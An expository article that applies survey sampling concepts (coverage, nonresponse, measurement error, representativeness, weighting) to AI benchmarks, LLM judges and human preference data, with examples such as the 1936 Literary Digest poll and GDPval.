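# Survey sampling for AI evaluation sets and human feedback

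## How samples support claims about populations

Survey sampling is the branch of statistics for learning about a large group by examining a small part of it. Governments use it to estimate unemployment from interviews with some households, and pollsters use it to forecast elections. AI developers make the same kind of inference. When they evaluate a model, they run it on some prompts (the questions and instructions people type) to predict how it will behave on many others. In preference training, they ask some people which responses they like to build a model that suits many more.

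Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and it fails on 40 of them, or 4%. To estimate the failure rate in next month's traffic, the developer would usually attach a margin of error to the 4%. For a proportion p in n independent random draws, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.04 and n = 1,000, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.8% to 5.2%. If users send ten million messages next month, the developer would expect between 280,000 and 520,000 failures.

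The reasoning behind such intervals and the name "confidence interval" both come from Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). The 95% means that if the developer drew many new samples of 1,000 prompts and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Neyman showed that this holds under random sampling whatever the unknown properties of the population.

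Neyman was arguing against samples that experts had picked by hand to resemble the whole population. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages matched the national ones on seven characteristics, but the sample often differed substantially from the country on others. A developer who assembles test prompts by hand runs the same risk. The shares of coding and medical questions may match the traffic while the questions are much easier than the ones users ask.

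De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, credit Horvitz and Thompson (1952) with showing that units can have different chances of entering a random sample, provided that the statistician knows those chances, none is zero, and each unit is weighted by the inverse of its chance. Statisticians call a sample that meets the first two conditions a probability sample.

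### Benchmarks, judges and preference data

Most public tests of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Different developers can run the same benchmark and compare results, but its tasks are usually not a random sample of anyone's traffic. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) uses multiple-choice questions, so a program can check responses against an answer key. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether responses violate safety standards in 12 hazard categories, such as self-harm and violent crime, and a simple answer key isn't enough to grade them. For such tasks, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's response according to written instructions.

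Pairwise preference data come from raters, people who score or compare model responses. Raters may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. In the pairwise format, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The public site Chatbot Arena collects these votes and uses them to rank models.

Developers also use such comparisons for training, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to give responses numerical scores, so that the response raters preferred in a comparison tends to score higher. The AI system then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the system towards responses that score well. A few thousand raters can therefore shape what millions of users see, including users who would have chosen differently.

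### The chain from population to result

The target population is all the units (prompts, conversations, tasks or people) that a claim is about. In the 4% case, it is next month's messages. The estimand is the exact quantity the developer wants to estimate, here the share of those messages on which the model fails. Because users haven't written those messages yet, the developer has to sample from something else, perhaps last month's logs. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the developer draws the sample.

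*Bit by Bit*, a textbook by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, follows a survey from the target population to the sampling frame, the sample, and finally the people who respond. Researchers then record the responses and report their results. Error can enter at each of these steps.

| Link | Evaluation prompts | Raters | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | All messages users will send next month | Everyone who will use the model | |
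| Sampling frame | Last month's logs, or a benchmark's question bank | Workers registered on one platform | Coverage error |
| Sample | The 1,000 prompts in the test | Workers who receive an invitation | Sampling error |
| Respondents | Prompts that yield a response and a grade | Workers who accept and finish | Nonresponse error |
| Recorded answers | The judge's pass or fail | The rater's choice between two responses | Measurement error |
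| Reported result | Failure rate, after any reweighting | Share preferring each model, after any reweighting | Adjustment error |

Survey researchers use the total survey error framework to account for the errors in an estimate. In the chapter *The total survey error framework*, Salganik divides these errors into two kinds. Errors of representation concern who or what ends up in the data, and errors of measurement concern what the researcher learns from them. Either kind alone produces bad estimates, so even perfect sampling does not make up for bad questions.

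Coverage error arises when the sampling frame leaves out part of the target population or includes units outside it. The course notes *Total Survey Error framework* illustrate this with an invented firm of ten employees and an outdated staff list. Two people on the list have left, and two new employees are missing from it. Mean earnings are 1,515 for the people on the list and 1,475 for the actual staff, so interviewing everyone on the list would still overestimate the mean by 40.

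Adjustment can make an estimate worse, as it does for the same firm. A random sample of eight from the outdated list contains five women and three men, with mean earnings of 1,506. The real staff is half women and half men, so the notes reweight the sample to equal shares, which moves the estimate to 1,512. That is closer to the mean of the list but further from the mean of the real staff, because weighting by sex doesn't correct the errors in the list.

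Nonresponse is the failure to obtain a rating or answer from a unit that was selected or could have given one. People may decline or stop participating, and prompts can go missing too. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave 36 AILuminate prompts to four models and dropped three cases in which a model refused, leaving 141 of 144 items. On a safety test, a refusal is often the right response, so the three missing items, though few, probably differ from the rest.

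Measurement error is the difference between the recorded rating or grade and the quantity it should record. A judge that misses one failure in five and makes no other mistakes will record a true failure rate of 5% as 4%.

The margin of 1.2 points covers only the sampling error row of the table, and only if the developer drew the 1,000 prompts at random. It leaves out errors from coverage, nonresponse, measurement and adjustment. Rao and Fuller (2017) note in *Sample Survey Theory and Methods* that early survey theory also concentrated on sampling error and largely ignored the rest. Groves and Lyberg (2010) add in *Total Survey Error* that most surveys still do not measure the other components, because the designs needed to do so are burdensome. They see the total survey error framework's lasting value in planning, when a researcher can weigh costs and errors against each other before collecting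 data.

Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. Biemer, de Leeuw and colleagues warn in *Total Survey Error in Practice* (2017) that efforts to reduce nonresponse may increase measurement error. For example, a company that presses reluctant raters to finish a long batch may get complete data but careless choices.

### Bias and variance

Salganik explains the two basic types of error by imagining 1,000 repetitions of the same survey. Variance is how much the estimates scatter, and bias is how far their average is from the true value. The mean squared error, a standard way to combine the two, equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

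Collecting more data of the same kind reduces variance but does not reduce bias. Suppose that the developer's logs hold only English messages, on which the model fails 4% of the time, and that a fifth of next month's messages will be in other languages, on which it fails 14% of the time. The true failure rate for the month is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%, which lies outside the interval of 2.8% to 5.2% from a sample of 1,000 prompts. Increasing the sample to 100,000 prompts lowers the root mean squared error only from about 2.09 to 2.00 percentage points, a reduction of less than a twentieth. The interval narrows to between 3.9% and 4.1%, which makes the result look far more certain.

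An estimate with a small bias and little scatter can be closer to the truth, on average, than an unbiased one that scatters widely. But when a sample has hundreds of thousands of records and nobody controlled how they arose, sampling variance is already small, and de Waal and Scholtus observe that biases from selection, coverage and measurement then matter more.

### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

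The standard example is a forecast of the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine *Literary Digest* posted ballots to about ten million people and received nearly 2.4 million back. The returns pointed to a comfortable victory for the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, over President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt instead won 62.5% of the votes for the two main candidates, compared with 42.9% in the magazine's count.

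For 2.4 million ballots, the margin-of-error formula gives 0.06 percentage points. The actual error was 19.6 points, about 300 times as large. Strictly speaking, there was no sampling error, because the magazine wrote to everyone on its list.

The usual explanation for the Literary Digest's wrong forecast in 1936 is that its list, drawn mainly from telephone directories and car registrations, over-represented the well-off. Salganik accepts this and adds nonresponse as a second cause. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that nonresponse caused most of the error. He uses a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received one of the magazine's ballots and whether they had returned it. After reweighting that poll, Lusinchi estimates that 53.9% of people with a telephone or a car had voted for Roosevelt, compared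 with 60.8% of all voters. Among people on the magazine's list, Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote was 56.6%, so the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. But nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

On these figures the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for 13.7. In 1988 the political scientist Peverill Squire had used the same Gallup poll to roughly calculate 11 points for the list and 7 for nonresponse. The data are too weak to settle the exact split. Only 764 people in the poll recalled receiving a ballot, and 64% of them said they had returned it, when the real rate was 24%. Lusinchi also had to adjust the figures for nonrespondents with correction factors taken from respondents, and calls the research "by no means definitive". Both analysts agree that a full response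 would have put Roosevelt ahead.

The *Literary Digest* took pride in publishing the returns of its 1936 presidential poll without weighting. The ballots had also asked how people voted in 1932, and Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, used those answers to weight the returns. With this weighting, the poll predicts a Roosevelt win, but its estimated vote shares still have a very large bias.

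### Random error that more prompts do not reduce

Random error also comes from sources other than which prompts or people enter the sample, and adding prompts does not reduce the error from those sources. In surveys, one such source is the interviewer. Each interviewer shifts answers in a slightly different direction, and the shift is the same for everyone that interviewer talks to. Rao and Fuller report that the resulting variance can dominate the total when there are few interviewers. In 1960, the US Census Bureau had households fill in their own forms by mail to remove this source of error.

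An LLM judge is much like an interviewer who conducts every interview. A lenient judge will be lenient whether it scores 1,000 prompts or 100,000. Adding prompts therefore doesn't reduce this error, but averaging over several judges does. Messing's "total evaluation error" framework, named after total survey error, accounts for this by estimating how much a score varies with the items, the wording of the instructions, the judge and repeated runs. On Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a figure that still depended on the choice of judge.

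In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the same ratios held for the chatbot that failed on 4% of its prompts, the margin of 1.2 points would grow to between 2.6 and 4 points. Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses several judges with several wordings, to find out where the variation lies before spending the budget on more items. The pilot can show how much the judges disagree, but checking whether any of them is right takes outside evidence, such as human labels or items with known answers.

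## Which population a score or preference is about

A developer who reports a 4% failure rate must say what the 4% is a share of, even if every judge and rater made no errors. The failure rate over a month's messages can differ widely from the rate the average user experiences, and neither has to be close to the rate on a benchmark. Developers often skip this question by calling their prompts or raters "representative", but the word has no definite meaning until they name the population and the unit (what counts as one case).

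*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) treats representativeness as a matter of degree: a sample is more representative the more closely it matches the target population on the characteristics the researcher cares about. The same sample can therefore be representative of one population or characteristic and not of another. A set of 1,000 prompts may resemble a company's English-language traffic but not its traffic as a whole, or match its traffic in length but not in topic.

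### Six senses of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what writers meant by "representative sampling". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists the six senses Kruskal and Mosteller found. The table applies each sense to a set of test prompts.

| Sense | Example | What it supports |
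|---|---|---|
| Assertion | The developer calls the prompts representative and gives no reason | Nothing |
| Absence of selective forces | Nothing favoured some prompts over others | An estimate with a margin of error, if the developer drew the prompts at random |
| Miniature | Topics and languages have the same shares as in the traffic | An estimate, so far as the matched features account for failures |
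| Typical or ideal case | Each prompt is an ordinary example of its kind | An illustration, but not a rate |
| Coverage | Every kind of prompt appears | A search for failures; an overall rate only with random selection within each kind and known shares |
| Specified method | The developer describes how the prompts were drawn | Whatever the method supports |

Dataset creators still often call their data representative without supporting the claim. For example, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions about time, whose creators took passages from Wikipedia and called the result "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

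Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* why no sample can be a complete miniature of its population, even though a miniature is more appealing. No one can check every characteristic, and the combinations of characteristics would have to match as well. Matching on a few characteristics can still work if they closely track the quantity of interest. Neyman used the example of a researcher who wants the average length of people's right arms and could measure people whose left arms are close to the average. Evaluators seldom know of a prompt characteristic that predicts failure as well as left-arm length predicts right-arm length.

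Chasalow and Levy point out that Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample, so a representative method can still produce a lopsided sample. Of the six senses of the word, only two can give a margin of error without assumptions about the population. The first is the absence of selective forces, made precise as a probability sample. The second is a specified method, if that method draws a probability sample.

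Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, defends the older idea that a sample should be a miniature of its population. Social scientists can rarely draw a truly random sample, so Zhao would have them judge a sample by its balance on all relevant features, however they obtained it. The inference then depends on a model of which features are relevant, and it can fail if the model omits one. Most AI evaluators can rarely draw a truly random sample either, but they can at least state which features they matched and why they expect those features to be enough.

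Coverage also conflicts with proportional likeness. A safety test with equal numbers of prompts from each of AILuminate's 12 hazard categories will reveal problems in rare categories. But its average failure rate applies to traffic split evenly among the 12 categories, and real traffic is unlikely to be split that way.

### These questions or similar questions

Benchmark scores raise the same problem, and it affects their margin of error. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often conflate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on "all potential test items similar to those included".

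The two have different variances. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes this with a two-stage model. The language model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities come from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The evaluator then runs each of n questions k times and averages the results.

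If the questions are fixed, only the answers vary, and the variance of the average is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by nk. If the questions are a random sample from a larger population, the variance has an additional term, σ²/n. Running the model more times on the same questions reduces the first term but not σ²/n.

If a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions in a 200-question benchmark and a 50% chance on the rest, its expected score is 70%. With one run per question, the 95% margin is 5.7 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 6.4 for generalized accuracy. With ten runs per question, the margins fall to 1.8 and 3.3 points. Unlimited runs would reduce the margin for benchmark accuracy to zero, but the margin for generalized accuracy would never fall below 2.8 points, because the evaluator would still have only 200 questions.

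NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and describes results for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated scores were similar for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators commonly use the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, which is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy.

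The NIST researchers also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. This narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further but required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. For example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models' success varied less between runs on the same table problem than between runs on the same logical argument, but it varied more from one table problem to another. Repeated runs would therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy less on the table problems.

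#### Does the wider universe exist?

NIST calls the wider set of questions a superpopulation. A finite population is a set of actual units that someone could in principle list, such as all the messages users sent in March. A superpopulation is a hypothetical larger set, or a process that could have produced the units at hand. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that statisticians were already arguing over the two ideas at a 1903 congress in Berlin.

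The objection to generalized accuracy is that people wrote the benchmark's questions rather than drawing them from a universe of similar ones. No question had a known chance of selection, so Neyman's guarantee does not apply. "Similar" is also ambiguous. It could mean whatever the same writers would produce under the same instructions, every graduate-level science question, or the questions that working scientists ask a chatbot. A model's accuracy could differ across these populations, so a single interval cannot apply to all of them.

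An evaluator can justify the score's confidence interval by defining the population as the questions that the same writers would produce if asked again. This definition is coherent, and the evaluator could test it by commissioning a second batch. The interval then estimates how much the score might change with the new batch, provided that the writers worked independently and didn't produce many versions of one idea. But this definition is of little use to a hospital choosing a model, because the hospital has little interest in what else those writers would have written.

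NIST's results show how hard it is to judge similarity by eye. The question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. A new set with the same subjects and labelled difficulty could therefore be much easier or harder for the models. Mixed models allow some checks on their assumptions, but only against the questions already in the benchmark. The interval for generalized accuracy is best read as the minimum uncertainty for any claim that goes beyond the fixed questions. The uncertainty is greater if the claim is about questions from a different source.

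### Messages, conversations, users and money

A developer with a complete log of real traffic has a finite population but still has to choose the unit. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the weights that define the target from the rates at which an evaluator samples each group. If group j has target weight qⱼ and failure rate fⱼ, the overall failure rate is the sum of qⱼfⱼ over all groups. The weights must add up to one, but the log doesn't determine what they should be.

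Suppose a chatbot has 101 customers in a month. One is a company that sends 9,000 messages in 300 conversations and pays $2,000. The other 100 are individuals who together send 1,000 messages in 200 conversations and pay $20 each. Model A fails on 1% of the company's messages and 10% of the individuals' messages. Model B fails on 2% and 5%, respectively. For simplicity, each group's failure rate is the same for all its customers and conversations.

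| Equal weight for each | Company's weight | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 90% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Conversation | 60% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Dollar paid | 50% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Customer | 1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |

Model A is better per message and worse by every other measure, even though all the measures use the same log and grades. The per-message rate is the right one for a manager who needs to know how many bad responses staff will have to correct. It is a poor measure of what customers experience, because Model A fails on a tenth of the messages from every customer but one.

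Evaluators also have to choose how to score a conversation. The table averages the failure rate within each conversation. If one bad response instead makes the whole conversation a failure, and Model A's 190 failures are all in different conversations, then 38% of the 500 conversations fail.

Weighting by money suits decisions about revenue, but it gives no weight to people who use a free service. Payment is also a rough measure of economic value, since a customer may pay the same for a message that saves a day's work as for one that settles a bet. Weighting by severity of harm assigns a weight to each failure, so one dangerous drug dose might count as much as a thousand wrong dates. The result is an average amount of harm, which a few rare failures can dominate.

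### When the mix changes the ranking

The reversal in that example depends on invented numbers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) looks for reversals in real data using BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, labeled by subject and skill. The researchers tested 15 models on test sets of 1,000 questions, repeating the simulation 100 times. They drew some sets at random, stratified others by subject, and matched the rest to the subject shares of either Chatbot Arena or MixEval, a benchmark designed to resemble real users' queries.

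In English, Qwen3-Next-80B led Qwen3-30B by 73.4% to 72.6% under random sampling but trailed by 72.7% to 74.4% with Chatbot Arena's subject shares. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error of about 2.8 points that each score would have on a single set of 1,000 questions, so a developer who drew one set could easily see either model ahead. Qwen3-Next-80B also led in English under the stratified and MixEval mixes, and in Korean under all four mixes.

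The English order may have changed because the two question sets have different mixes of subjects. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the Chatbot Arena questions, compared with more than half of MixEval. Qwen3-Next-80B was ahead by 2.5 points in those subjects, while Qwen3-30B was ahead by 9.6 points in technology. In a test with only these two subject groups, Qwen3-30B would lead if technology made up more than about 21% of the questions.

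Even the "technology" category covers topics on which models rank differently. On questions about artificial intelligence, Qwen3-30B scored 87.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B only 51.8%, but Qwen3-Next-80B was slightly ahead on coding questions. The technology score would mislead a developer whose users mostly write code.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also shows how researchers can claim that a test matches a use without enough evidence. For a legal chatbot, the paper gives equal weight to legal questions, reasoning questions and questions that call for a free-form answer. Qwen3-30B came first on this test, with 70.7% to Qwen3-Next-80B's 69.8%. Yet on the legal questions alone it scored 63.8%, behind Qwen3-Next-80B at 66.8% and Llama-3-70B at 67.7%. The equal weights are a judgement about what matters in legal work, and a count of real clients' questions might give quite different weights.

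Reweighting doesn't always change a ranking. Hait reanalysed the results of 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects under three sets of weights. The first counted every subject equally, the second counted every question equally, and the third doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The top model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 79.7%, 79.6% and 77.6%, but all 15 models kept the same rank. Hait cautions that the three sets of weights are close to one another, so the result is weak evidence about how a large change in use would affect the ranking.

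The order of the top two models in Hait's data, however, stays the same under any weighting of these subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat the runner-up in all 57, by between 0.3 and 31.6 points, and a weighted average of positive differences is always positive. A developer can run the same check before debating weights. If one model leads in every group, the weights affect only the size of its lead. If each model leads in some groups, as with the two Qwen models, the developer has to decide which population the comparison is for. The check covers only the groups in the test, and a model that leads on a subject as a whole may still trail on the part of it that users ask about.

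### Whose preferences count

For human feedback, the units are people, and choosing the population is harder because the choice is partly moral. For example, a tool that drafts rejection letters for job applicants might have 200 recruiters as users, 30% of whom want the letters to give detailed reasons. The letters might go to 20,000 applicants, 90% of whom want detailed reasons. Support for detailed reasons would then be 30% in a survey of current users and 89% in a survey of everyone directly affected.

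Current users are the natural population for a claim about customer satisfaction, but they exclude people who tried the tool and stopped using it, and people who never use it but are affected by its results. A country's residents are a better choice when a government wants to know what rules the public would accept, and a census provides totals for weighting them. But most residents will never have applied for a job through this tool, so their views may be less informed and their stake smaller. "Everyone affected" comes closest to covering those with something at stake, but nobody has a list of them, and someone must decide how indirect an effect can be and still count.

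Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, build their case on this widest group. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Their argument about who should give feedback runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system has a stakeholder population, the people it will affect, and ideally its developers would take all their preferences into account.
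2. Asking all of them is often infeasible.
3. Developers must then ask a smaller group. A suitable group is one whose feedback would lead to nearly the same system as feedback from everyone.
4. Developers should therefore choose raters so that they can stand in for the stakeholder population.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing the group with methods borrowed from citizens' assemblies and stratified sampling. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or delegate their say to people they trust. In practice, developers have mostly recruited raters through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which don't guarantee that the third step holds.

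The first premise is the main moral claim, and Conitzer and colleagues introduce it as an assumption, though they argue that broad input would be fairer, improve accuracy on factual questions and win wider acceptance. A company that aims only to please its customers could reject the premise and still sample those customers perfectly. The third premise is statistical, but it is tested by whether the resulting systems behave alike. Raters who match the stakeholders in age and sex could fail that test if they differ from them in the opinions that shape the system.

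Even feedback from every stakeholder would not settle how the system should behave. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three established voting rules each put a different option first. The estimand for preferences therefore includes a population, a unit and a rule for combining the preferences. Standard preference training applies such a rule when it fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, but its developers may never have chosen the rule deliberately.

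#### Expertise

One objection is that many questions have right answers that most stakeholders don't know. A pharmacist is a better judge of a drug dose than a random sample of patients. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting over factual questions to argue that input from more people makes answers more accurate. Whether it does depends on how accurate the individual judgements are. If 101 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

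The objection succeeds for facts, where the estimand is the correct answer, not anyone's preference. It is weaker for values. A pharmacist knows which dose is dangerous, but has no special authority on how bluntly a chatbot should discuss a terminal illness. Many prompts involve both facts and values, and a developer could ask experts about the facts and stakeholders about how to convey them. Alternatively, stakeholders could delegate their say on medical questions to pharmacists.

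#### Jurisdiction

A model may serve people in a hundred countries with different laws and customs. If every stakeholder has equal weight, large countries will outvote small ones on matters that the small ones regard as their own, such as how to discuss their elections or their religious law. A developer could avoid this by defining a separate population for each country and adjusting the model's behaviour to match. But some responses affect people in other countries, as when a user asks for help defrauding people abroad. Even if everyone affected should count, someone must decide how much each person counts before survey methods can apply those weights.

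#### People who cannot be asked

Conitzer and colleagues accept that some stakeholders, such as small children and non-human animals, cannot readily express their preferences, and suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for them. People not yet born cannot express preferences either. No sampling design can give these stakeholders a chance of answering for themselves, so no sample of raters can be a probability sample of the whole stakeholder population. If the representatives share a mistaken idea of what a child or an animal wants, researchers have no answers from the children or animals to check it against.

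## Coverage of prompts and tasks

Once developers have chosen a population, they need a source of prompts to sample from, called the frame, which can have two kinds of coverage error. Undercoverage means that the frame misses part of the population. For example, if a test is meant to represent current use, last year's logs have undercoverage if users have since begun asking the model to operate a web browser. Overcoverage means that the frame includes units from outside the population, such as requests for a feature that the company has withdrawn.

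### How much a gap matters

Let U be the share of the target population that the frame leaves out. Let C be the model's average score on the covered part and M its average on the missing part. The true average is (1 − U)C + UM, but even a perfect random sample from the frame estimates only C. The bias is the difference between the two:

C − [(1 − U)C + UM] = U(C − M)

In words, the bias equals the uncovered share times the difference between the covered and uncovered averages.

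Suppose chat makes up 70% of an assistant's use, and the model succeeds on 95% of it. The other 30% is agentic work, in which the model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, and it succeeds on 80% of that. The true success rate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%. A test with only chat prompts gives 95%, which is 4.5 points too high (0.3 × 15). As with the English-only logs, adding more chat prompts would not reduce this error.

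If the model performs equally well on the tasks the test includes and those it omits, even a large gap in coverage does no harm. When performance differs, the effect also depends on the size of the gap. If only 2% of use is missing, a difference of 50 points moves the score by just one point. But developers rarely know M. If they know only that the test leaves out 30% of use, the true success rate could be anywhere from 66.5%, if every agentic task fails, to 96.5%, if every one succeeds.

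The bias may not cancel out when a developer compares two models. A second model that succeeds on 93% of chat tasks and 92% of agentic tasks would score two points lower on the chat test, but its true success rate, 92.7%, is 2.2 points higher.

The bias from overcoverage is the share of the frame that lies outside the population times the difference between the average outside the population and the average inside it. If a tenth of the prompts concern the withdrawn feature, and the model succeeds on 65% of those and 95% of the rest, the score is 92%, which is 3 points too low. A developer who recognises such prompts can delete them.

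Undercoverage is harder to fix, and the fix depends on whether the test includes too few prompts of some kind or none at all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test prompts are agentic and the rest are chat. The raw score would be about 94.3%, which is too high because agentic work makes up 5% of the test but 30% of use. Weighting the agentic results at 30% and the chat results at 70% corrects the estimate to 90.5% on average. But its 95% margin of error is 3.5 points, compared with 1.8 if the developer had tested 300 agentic prompts and 700 chat prompts. If the test contains no agentic prompts, weighting cannot correct the estimate because there are no agentic results to weight.

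Whether a kind of use is underrepresented or missing also depends on how finely the developer divides uses into categories. If all 50 agentic prompts are about booking travel, raising their weight to 30% makes travel booking stand in for everything else agents do.

### How researchers choose benchmark items

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

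According to the review, 27.0% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling (taking items that were easy to obtain), and 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. The figure for convenience sampling may be too low, because the paper reports elsewhere that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and that "another 27.0%" combined it with other methods, which would total 39.3%. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

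Random sampling does not guarantee coverage either, because researchers first choose what to sample from. One benchmark in the review tests whether models can rewrite informal text in academic style, using text sampled from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Its random sample supports claims about that kind of text on Semantic Scholar, but not about the rough drafts students paste into a chatbot.

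Human exams and other existing sources supplied items for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Exams are convenient because they come with answers, but they leave out requests with no agreed answer, such as advice on whether to accept a job offer. They can also omit part of the skill they test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles large numbers. Exams also rarely repeat a question in several wordings, though slight rewording can change a language model's answer.

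### Public chat logs

Logs of real conversations contain the vague and open-ended requests that exams lack, but researchers can publish only conversations that users have agreed to release or have already made public. WildChat holds about 3.2 million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to find 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links.

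All three are opt-in samples, so each person's or record's chance of inclusion is unknown. They leave out the requests that companies' own software sends to a model, and probably contain few of the conversations people most want to keep private.

How researchers collect a log also affects what it contains. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat as toxic, 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.1% in WildChat. A developer estimating how often users send such messages could get a rate about twice as high from WildChat as from either of the other logs.

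The mix of requests also varies by platform. Yan and colleagues sorted user messages by topic and found that 63.3% of those sent to Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, were requests for information, compared with 34.2% of those sent to ChatGPT. Only 1.2% of Perplexity messages were self-expression, so a developer who drew a test from Perplexity logs would learn little about how a model responds to people who want to talk about their feelings.

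### GDPval

Developers can use a list of occupations to find kinds of work that appear in neither exams nor chat logs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from such a list. Each task asks for a piece of professional work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts then compare the model's version with a human professional's in a blind test.

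OpenAI used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The selection went as follows.

| Step | How OpenAI chose | Type of choice | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | The nine that each contribute over 5% of US GDP | Fixed rule | Smaller sectors |
| Occupations | Those with the highest total wages in each sector, if at least 60% of their tasks are digital; nominally five per sector, 44 in all | Fixed rule, with a cutoff set by judgement and task labels from GPT-4o | Mostly manual occupations, and those with smaller total wages |
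| Experts | Applicants with at least four years' experience who passed an interview and a quiz; under 10% got through | Self-selection, then judgement | Junior workers, and anyone who did not apply |
| Tasks | At least 30 per occupation, which the experts based on their own work and reviewers helped revise | Judgement | Work that the experts did not think of or could not share |
| Public subset | Five tasks per occupation, 220 of the full 1,320 | No random draw described | The other 1,100 tasks |

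The paper describes no random draw at any step. OpenAI published its rules for choosing sectors and occupations, so another team could repeat that choice, but this doesn't make the tasks a probability sample of the work in these occupations.

GDPval covers a smaller share of that work when the work is divided more finely. The 220 public tasks involve 71% of O*NET's 35 skills and 63% of its 41 general work activities, but only 14% of 1,470 specific tasks. OpenAI also excluded tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. These exclusions leave out much of what nurses and property managers do, although both jobs are partly digital.

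OpenAI's automated screening flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work. Leaving out quick jobs probably lowers the score, because models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. Leaving out vague requests probably has the opposite effect, since GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI removed context from the prompts, cutting them to 42% of their original length on average.

In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of seven models, experts judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's. The test used about 220 computer tasks, most of them clearly specified, that experienced professionals considered typical of their occupations. Reviewers rated the tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, but a set of typical cases isn't enough to estimate a rate. The 47.6% is therefore not the share of these occupations' work that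 the model could do, let alone a share of the economy. The $3 trillion a year that people in the 44 occupations earn also pays for work that GDPval leaves out, such as phone calls and meetings.

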